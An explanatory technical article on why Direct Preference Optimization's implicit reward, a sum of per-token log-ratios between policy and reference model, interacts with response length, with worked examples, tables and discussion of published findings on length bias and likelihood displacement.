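# Why DPO's implicit reward scales with response length

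## How DPO turns a language model into a reward function

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. Training raises the model's probability for the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without RLHF's separate scoring model or reinforcement learning loop. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest edition November 2026) that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. Developers still use DPO and its relatives extensively in leading models because they are simple to run.

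DPO scores a response without a separate scoring model, using a formula based on the model's own probabilities. The formula adds one term for each token in the response, which is why people suspect it of making DPO-trained models wordy.

### Tokens and the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the response, and repeats until it draws an end-of-sequence token. The end token is part of the response, so stopping has a probability like any other continuation.

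The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $\pi$ is the model, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and a model gives probability 0.6 to "Paris" as the first token, 0.5 to a full stop after it, and 0.9 to ending there. The response "Paris." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. An ordinary answer of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of "Paris." is log 0.6 + log 0.5 + log 0.9, or about −1.31 (natural logarithms throughout). No factor exceeds 1, so an extra token can never raise the total.

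### Preference pairs and the goal of training

A preference pair consists of a chosen response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues' data included human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and 170,000 dialogues that each end in two replies and a label for the one a human preferred. According to Lambert, most popular datasets are now synthetic and use a strong model as the judge. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

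A comparison shows which response won and not by how much. To get from comparisons to scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance of winning:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

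Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Real preferences fit this model only roughly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, that people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that annotators differ. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt, and this property matters a great deal for DPO.

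In classical RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to produce responses with a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the initial policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from this reference. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and because a policy that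 maximised reward alone would collapse onto a single top-scoring answer. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence.

### From the objective to the DPO loss in four steps

**The optimal policy.** For any fixed reward function the objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$, and the reward term can move into the denominator of the logarithm, which becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. That expression does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy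 has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with every response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point, the optimal policy makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets a modest difference in reward move the policy far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and $\beta = 0.5$ for the Reddit summaries.

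The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write.

**Solving for the reward.** Instead of going from a reward to its policy, one can go the other way. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Anyone who had the optimal policy could therefore read the reward off it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

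**Cancelling the prompt-only term.** The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The chosen and the rejected response answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

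The sum that nobody could compute is gone.

**The logistic loss.** Nobody has $\pi^*$ either, so DPO puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

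Here $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of a whole response, and the average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The formula is the standard loss for a binary classifier. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, and developers can compute the reference model's two in advance.

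This loss contains no KL divergence term, and beta appears only as a multiplier. Raheja and Pochhi stress that the KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but that nothing enforces it during training. Beta determines how far the probabilities must move to fit a given preference. For the predicted chance of the chosen response winning to reach 90%, the margin has to reach about 2.2. That requires a gap of 4.4 between the two log-ratios at $\beta = 0.5$, and a gap of 22 at $\beta = 0.1$.

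Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute how much the derivation guarantees. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response $e^{10}$ times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen response's true reward is 0.5 higher, and beta is 0.1. The reweighting then favours the chosen response by a factor of $e^5$, but the rejected one is still about 150 times as likely. The DPO loss can fall anyway, because it measures only the gain over the reference model. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO matches RLHF only where the optimal policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Exceptions must be common when responses differ in length, because a long response usually has a much lower total probability than a short one. By the algebra above, the difference in reward still equals beta times the difference in log-ratio, whichever response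 ends up more probable. The objection therefore affects what the trained policy will write but not the form of the reward.

### The reward as a sum over tokens

Each of the two terms in the margin is a score for one response. Rafailov and colleagues call it the reward that the language model implicitly defines, and the usual name is now the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

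The implicit reward is positive for a response that has become more probable since training began and negative for one that has become less probable. Omitting the $Z(x)$ term does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function can take this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt, including one that ignores length. So the form does not by itself make the model prefer long or short answers, though training may do so in practice.

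The probabilities in the formula are those of whole responses, and each is a product over the same tokens. The ratio of two such products is a product of ratios, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term of the sum is a token log-ratio. In the capital of France example, if the reference model has the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and training changes them to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the token log-ratios are 0.29, 0.18 and 0. They add up to 0.47, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the response "Paris." has an implicit reward of 0.047. The end token contributes nothing here only because its probability did not change.

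The sum in DPO's implicit reward follows from the RLHF objective and was not chosen as a way of scoring text. The objective compares distributions over whole responses, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The KL penalty introduces a logarithm, which turns this product into a sum with one term per token and no division by length. A developer may have good reasons to divide by the number of tokens, but the resulting score is no longer the reward for which the policy solves the original objective.

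*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) reaches the same result with a token-level derivation. It treats each token as a separate decision with its own reward, and assumes that preferences between responses depend on their total rewards. It defines the value of a partial response as the reward the best policy can expect from that point on, net of the KL penalty. Beta times a token's log-ratio then equals the token's reward plus the change in value it causes. When these terms are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel and the value after the end token is zero, which leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for the chosen and rejected responses, so it cancels when they are compared, just as $Z(x)$ did. Since each term includes a change in value, a token's log-ratio can be large because of what the token makes likely later,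 even if its own reward is small.

### Answers twice as long as the data

The derivation doesn't specify how long an answer should be. Yet Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that models trained with DPO on two standard datasets wrote answers averaging about twice the length of the responses they had trained on.

The growth may come from the preference data. Raheja and Pochhi attribute it to judges who prefer longer answers and to chosen responses that are systematically longer than the rejected ones. It may also come from the summed reward itself. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) identified the sum as a source of bias, and *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, replaces it with an average for the same reason.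 The direction of this second effect is disputed, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the raw sum favours shorter responses.

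## What summing over tokens does to the reward

Both sides of this dispute tend to treat the number of tokens as if it pushed the reward in a fixed direction. Length actually enters the reward as a multiplier. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in a response and $m$ its mean log-ratio, the average of its token log-ratios. A sum equals the number of its terms times their average, so the implicit reward is

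$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \, T \, m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Beta and $T$ are always positive, so the sign of the reward is the sign of $m$.

### Before training, every response scores zero

The policy normally starts out equal to the reference model, so every token log-ratio begins at 0. At that point, $m = 0$ and the implicit reward is zero for answers of any length.

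If the reference model gives tokens an average log-probability of −1, a 100-token response has a total of −100 and a 300-token response has −300. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses this gap to argue that the raw sum favours shorter responses. The gap is real, but the DPO loss subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. At the start of training the two are equal, so the difference is zero for both responses.

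Summing log-probabilities gives longer responses lower scores, but this doesn't necessarily make the trained model write shorter ones, even when the score has no reference model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a method related to DPO that scores a response by the policy's average log-probability per token. When they replaced the average with the sum, the trained model wrote long and repetitive text. Their explanation is that when the chosen response is longer, its summed log-probability starts far below that of the rejected response, so training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to reverse the order.

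### After training, length multiplies the change

Once the policy has moved away from the reference model, $m$ is no longer zero. A value of 0.02 means the policy makes a typical token about 2% more likely than the reference model does. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 100-token response with that average has an implicit reward of 0.2, and a 300-token response has 0.6. With $m = -0.02$, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.6. Of two responses with the same $m$, the longer one scores higher if $m$ is positive and lower if it is negative. The sign of $m$ depends on how training changed the text's probability and on which model wrote the text.

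The condition "with the same $m$" matters because lengthening a response usually changes $m$ too. Each added token changes the reward by beta times its own log-ratio. Adding twenty tokens of pleasantries that are equally likely under both models raises $T$ and lowers $m$ in proportion, so the reward does not change.

Published descriptions often leave out these conditions. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), the log-ratio tends to increase with response length, which makes DPO favour needlessly long answers. The log-ratio increases with length only when $m$ is positive. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) more carefully say that the absolute value of the implicit reward grows in proportion to length, which allows for negative rewards but still assumes that $m$ is about the same for long and short responses.

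To support the claim, they took 32 solutions that the model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B had written to one problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed a running total of the token log-ratios against the base model Qwen2.5-7B for each solution. All 32 totals rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to have higher final totals. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones in such tasks, so the total is a poor guide to correctness. This small measurement covers only one problem and a model trained by reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The solutions also came from the trained model itself, and $m$ is normally positive for such solutions.

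### The average and the spread grow at different rates

Length affects the reward even when the token log-ratios average zero, because rewards vary more among longer responses. If the log-ratios in a response are random draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, their total over $T$ tokens has mean $T\mu$. If the draws are also independent, their variances add up to $Ts^2$, so the total has standard deviation $s\sqrt{T}$. Tokens in real text depend on their neighbours, but as long as that dependence fades with distance, the standard deviation still grows with the square root of $T$ and only the constant factor changes.

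Suppose $\mu = 0.02$, $s = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At 100 tokens, the implicit reward averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. At 400 tokens, it averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Quadrupling the length quadruples the average but only doubles the standard deviation. The average equals the standard deviation at 225 tokens and exceeds it at greater lengths.

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) accept that the reference model gives DPO an implicit length normalization, but object that the variance of the log-ratio increases with response length. They give this as their reason for dividing the reward by length, in a single sentence without a derivation or a measurement. Dividing by length overcorrects for the growing spread, because the standard deviation of $m$ is $s/\sqrt{T}$, so short responses now have the noisiest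 scores.

Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured the spread of the summed log-ratio in reinforcement learning. The sum has the same form as in DPO, but it compares the current policy with the slightly older version that wrote the training samples. They modelled text generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state, here a limited window of recent tokens. A central limit theorem for such chains predicts that the sum is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation that grows with $\sqrt{T}$. Across 217,454 samples, the fit was good apart from slightly heavy tails, and the standard deviation was about $0.03\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.3 at 100 tokens and 3 at 10,000.

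The average in their data was small next to the spread, and they set it to zero because the two policies barely differed. They warn that this assumption may not hold in other settings. It probably doesn't hold for DPO, because the reference model stays frozen while the policy keeps changing. The square-root rule also applies only to variation around a common average. If training has made one style of answer more likely and another less likely, responses differ in their underlying averages, and the spread from those differences grows in proportion to $T$.

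A wider spread puts long answers further from zero in both directions, so in a ranking of many samples they would be common at the bottom as well as the top, and spread alone would not favour them. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers per prompt from a DPO-trained model, ranked them by the model's own implicit reward, and labelled the top answer the winner and the bottom one the loser. If only the spread had grown with length, winners and losers should have had about the same average length. The winners were 1,031 characters longer on average, so the reward itself must have risen with length.

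Chen and colleagues then subtracted 0.023 from the reward for every character, which reduced the difference to −21 characters. They had chosen this penalty to bring the difference as close to zero as possible, so a small remainder was expected. The experiment also cannot show whether the longer answers were better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the original difference came from human annotators' preference for verbose answers, although winners and losers in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the model's DPO training, were nearly equal in length.

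### Splitting the margin

DPO's loss depends on the margin between two responses, so what matters in training is how length enters a difference. With subscripts $w$ for the chosen and $l$ for the rejected response, the margin is $\beta (T_w m_w - T_l m_l)$. Simple algebra, rather than any published result, splits it into two parts:

$$\beta \left[ \frac{T_w + T_l}{2}\,(m_w - m_l) \; + \; (T_w - T_l)\,\frac{m_w + m_l}{2} \right]$$

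Multiplying out the brackets gives back the original expression. The first term is the difference between the two responses' mean per-token log-ratios, multiplied by their average length. The second term is the length artefact, which is the difference in token count multiplied by the average of the two means. It is zero if the responses are equally long or if $m_w = -m_l$.

The table applies the split to five made-up pairs at $\beta = 0.1$.

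| Chosen response | Rejected response | Per-token part | Length part | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens, $m = 0.02$ | 100 tokens, $m = 0.02$ | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 300 tokens, $m = -0.02$ | 100 tokens, $m = -0.02$ | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 100 tokens, $m = 0.03$ | 300 tokens, $m = 0.02$ | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 300 tokens, $m = 0.03$ | 100 tokens, $m = 0.02$ | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| 300 tokens, $m = -0.02$ | 100 tokens, $m = -0.03$ | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

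In the first two rows, the responses have the same mean log-ratio per token, so the whole margin comes from length. A margin of +0.4 corresponds to a predicted 60% chance that the chosen response wins, and −0.4 to 40%. In the third row, the short chosen answer is better per token but still loses. Because the rejected answer is three times as long, the chosen answer would need a mean log-ratio three times the rejected answer's to tie, which is 0.06 instead of its actual 0.03. The fourth row has the same per-token advantage with the lengths swapped, and the margin is one point higher. In the last row, the chosen answer is again better per token, but its extra length lowers its reward because both averages are negative.

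Lu, Li and colleagues argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. Their claim follows from the split when $m_w + m_l$ is positive, but the error reverses when that sum is negative. They also considered a variant that multiplies the difference between the two mean log-ratios by the average length of the pair. Apart from notation, this variant is the first part of the split without the second.

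The first part also depends on length. A per-token difference of 0.01 contributes 0.2 to the margin when the two responses average 200 tokens, and 2 when they average 2,000. *Limite 1B*, whose preference pairs consist of long mathematical solutions, averages over tokens, citing the growth of the summed margin with token count. Both parts can cause this growth, but only the second can turn a per-token advantage into a deficit in the total.

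Calling the second part an artefact assumes that responses should be compared per token, which DPO's derivation doesn't support. For the optimal policy, beta times the total log-ratio equals the true reward, apart from the prompt-only term, so two answers that people value equally should have equal totals. If each total is 4, a 300-token answer has $m = 0.013$ and a 100-token answer has $m = 0.04$. With the longer answer as the chosen one, the per-token part of the margin is −0.53 and the length part is +0.53, so they cancel. The sum causes trouble only when $m$ doesn't shrink this way as answers get longer, because length then adds or removes reward without a basis in the judges' preferences. How often this happens in trained models can't be derived from the algebra.

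### Does the reference model already correct for length?

Meng and colleagues, however, write that although DPO's reward is not explicitly divided by length, the ratio between the policy and the reference model can implicitly counteract length bias. Ahrabian and colleagues conceded the same point before raising their objection about variance.

The claim is partly right. Suppose the reference model gives tokens an average log-probability of −1.00 and the trained policy gives them −0.98.

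| | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability | −98 | −294 | −196 |
| Reference model's log-probability | −100 | −300 | −200 |
| Summed log-ratio | +2 | +6 | +4 |

The policy's raw log-probability is 196 lower for the long answer than for the short one. After subtracting the reference model's log-probability, the long answer scores 4 higher. The subtraction therefore cancels the drop in log-probability that each extra token causes in any language model. It does not cancel $T$ times $m$, because subtracting a baseline does not divide the sum by length.

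Meng and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood on held-out data. The average log-likelihood is the policy's log-probability divided by the number of tokens, and the Spearman correlation compares rank orders on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO itself. They credit the reference model for DPO's improvement over the unnormalized version.

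These correlations describe likelihood, which is a different quantity from the implicit reward. The two are related as follows:

$$\frac{1}{T} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + m$$

Suppose DPO gave every response the same mean log-ratio per token, 0.02. Every average log-likelihood would rise by 0.02, so their ranking and their correlation with length would stay the same as in the reference model. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward would be 0.002 times the number of tokens, so it would correlate perfectly with length. Average log-likelihood can therefore have a low correlation with length even when the reward depends only on length.

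Meng and colleagues also found that SimPO's correlation was close to that of the model before preference training. DPO's higher correlation suggests that $m$ tended to increase with response length, but $m$ could still have been negative. For example, a rise in $m$ from −0.03 at 100 tokens to −0.02 at 300 would raise the likelihood correlation, even though the summed log-ratio would fall from −3 to −6.

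In the same paper, the average log-likelihood ranked the rejected response first in almost half of the training pairs where DPO's implicit reward ranked the chosen one first. Although DPO had the higher correlation with response length, SimPO models wrote longer answers than DPO models in three of the four training setups, by up to 26% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the correlation does not fully reflect the length of a model's answers.

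Park and colleagues trained models with $\beta = 0.1$ and fitted a straight line to implicit reward against answer length. On the preference data, the correlation was weak or absent. But on answers generated by the trained policies, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68. So the reference model does not always remove the dependence on length. The ranking experiment by Chen and colleagues, which also used a policy's own answers, supports this conclusion.

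*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites both of Park and colleagues' results to support the view that length bias is a structural weakness of DPO-like objectives. That description is incomplete, because the results differ even though the same formula, with the same sum over tokens, scored both sets of answers. The difference must come from $m$. On the preference data, $m$ either averages near zero or shrinks as responses get longer, but on the policy's own answers it does neither.

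## Why the same model can reward or penalise length

The mean log-ratio $m$ depends on which model generated the text. Because a KL divergence is never negative, a trained policy on average assigns more probability than the reference model does to text the policy generated, and less to text the reference model generated. Extra tokens therefore tend to raise the reward of the policy's answers and lower the reward of the reference model's. This can happen even if training hasn't changed the length of the policy's answers.

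### The expected log-ratio of the next token

Take a prompt and an unfinished response. The policy gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, and the reference model gives it $q(v)$. The token log-ratio is $\log p(v)/q(v)$, whichever model picks the token. Its average depends on the writer, because the two models pick tokens at different rates. The first sum below is the average when the policy writes, and the second is the average when the reference model writes:

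$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le 0$$

The signs follow from the inequality $\log z \le z - 1$, which holds for every positive $z$. With $z = p(v)/q(v)$, the second sum is at most $\sum_v q(v)\,(p(v)/q(v) - 1)$. That equals the sum of all $p(v)$ minus the sum of all $q(v)$, which is $1 - 1 = 0$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ proves the first inequality. Both averages are zero only if the models agree on every token.

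The chain rule for KL divergence extends this to whole responses. Since a response's log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is a sum over tokens, its expected value is the sum of the tokens' expected values. For responses the policy writes, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_{t \ge 1} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

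Steps after the end token count as zero. Each term of the sum is the expected change in the running total at one step. No term is negative, so the expected running total never falls. For responses the reference model writes, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

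and the expected running total never rises.

### A language with two words

Suppose a language has only two words, A and B, and the policy and reference model both choose each word independently of the ones before. The reference model gives each word a probability of 0.5. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The log-ratio is $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182$ for A and $\log(0.4/0.5) = -0.223$ for B.

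In the policy's text, the average is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about +0.020 per word. In the reference model's text, it is 0.5 × 0.182 − 0.5 × 0.223, or about −0.020. The table gives the average implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$ for text from these two sources and two others.

| Writer | Share of first word | Average log-ratio per word | Reward at 100 words | Reward at 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
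| Reference model | 50% | −0.020 | −0.20 | −0.61 |
| Someone else | 55% | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Policy | 60% | +0.020 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Someone else | 70% | +0.061 | +0.61 | +1.82 |

Individual texts vary around these averages. About 96% of the policy's 300-word texts have a positive reward, compared with about 4% of the reference model's.

The other two writers matter because preference data often come from people or from other models. If $Q$ is the distribution of a writer's responses, adding and subtracting $\log Q$ gives

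$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The average is positive if training has moved the policy closer to that writer and negative if it has moved the policy further away.

### Finished answers of different lengths

The argument so far describes the running total of the implicit reward as a single response grows. Comparing finished answers is different because long answers are a selected group, made up of those in which the model repeatedly continued instead of ending the response.

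Suppose the two models differ only in when they stop. At each step, the policy ends the response with probability 0.02 and the reference model with probability 0.01. The end token then has a log-ratio of $\log 2 = 0.69$, and every earlier token has a log-ratio of $\log(0.98/0.99) = -0.010$. These add up to 0.50 for a finished answer of 20 tokens and −1.33 for one of 200 tokens. Among the policy's own finished answers, reward falls linearly with length. Yet the expected running total rises at every step, because the expected gain from stopping is larger than the expected loss from continuing. If the two stopping probabilities are swapped, longer finished answers score higher.

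A short calculation separates this effect from the one in the two-word language. Let $P_\theta(T)$ and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}(T)$ be the probabilities that each model writes an answer of exactly $T$ tokens. The probability of an answer is the probability of its length times its probability among answers of that length. Taking log-ratios and averaging over the policy's answers with $T$ tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\rho_\theta(y) \mid T\big] = \log\frac{P_\theta(T)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(T)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, T)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, T)\big)$$

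The first term, the frequency term, increases with $T$ if training has shifted the policy towards longer answers. The second, the wording term, measures how much the two models' wording differs between answers of the same length. It is never negative, and it grows with $T$ as long as the wording differs throughout the answer. If training changed only the opening sentence, this term would soon level off.

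For the reference model's answers, the frequency term is the same and the wording term becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, T)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, T))$. A learned preference for length therefore raises the reward of long answers from either model, while a difference in wording raises the reward of the policy's long answers and lowers the reward of the reference model's.

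### Why the chosen response often loses reward

Before DPO, developers usually train a model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to predict good answers token by token. The original DPO recipe recommends SFT on the chosen responses and uses the resulting model as the reference. The chosen responses then resemble the reference model's text, so their reward should fall once DPO training starts to change the policy.

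Rafailov and colleagues made this argument in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* to explain a decline in implicit rewards that practitioners had already noticed. They trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on pairs of Reddit post summaries. When they ran SFT first, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected summaries fell during DPO, while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average reward showed little trend, and the reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

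Their derivation treats the chosen responses as samples from the reference model, which is only approximately true. The formula for other writers needs only the weaker assumption that SFT on the chosen responses has minimised $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)$, where $Q$ is the distribution they come from. Any later change to the model then increases the divergence, so the average log-ratio of the chosen responses must fall. If developers skip SFT, stop it early or run it on other data, DPO can still move the policy towards the chosen responses.

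The decline doesn't necessarily make the model worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared the average reward of held-out chosen summaries with the trained models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. As the chosen reward fell below zero, win rates first improved and then got worse. They conclude that some decline is necessary for improvement under the standard recipe.

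Researchers now use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen response. SFT on the chosen responses can cause it, but it also happens without that step. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) applied DPO directly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for general use, using Reddit summaries. The chosen summaries still became less probable on average, and their probability kept falling over four passes through the data. Of the summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three.

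Pipano and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on the fact that DPO's loss depends only on responses in the dataset. They show that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises departures from the reference model on those responses alone. At that objective's optimum, every response in the dataset has at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The total log-ratio for each response in the dataset is therefore at most −1. This bound is the same for responses of any length, so it predicts that the total falls but not that it falls further for longer responses. It also applies only to optimal solutions, not to the path that training takes.

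*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including limited model capacity and pairs whose two responses are very similar. When two responses share most of their wording, lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. Another possible cause is the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of a rejected response shifts probability to the tokens that were already most likely, and the chosen response also becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found squeezing alongside falling log-probabilities for both chosen and rejected responses in Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, after SFT and then DPO on dialogues.

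The chosen reward can stay positive. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3, a model that handles images and text, on about 320,000 pairs at $\beta = 0.1$. Under standard DPO, the chosen reward rose at first, then declined from about step 1,000 and settled near +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. Huang and colleagues call the chosen reward's drop from its peak likelihood displacement. But a reward of +2 is a log-ratio of +20, so the chosen responses were still far more probable than before training.

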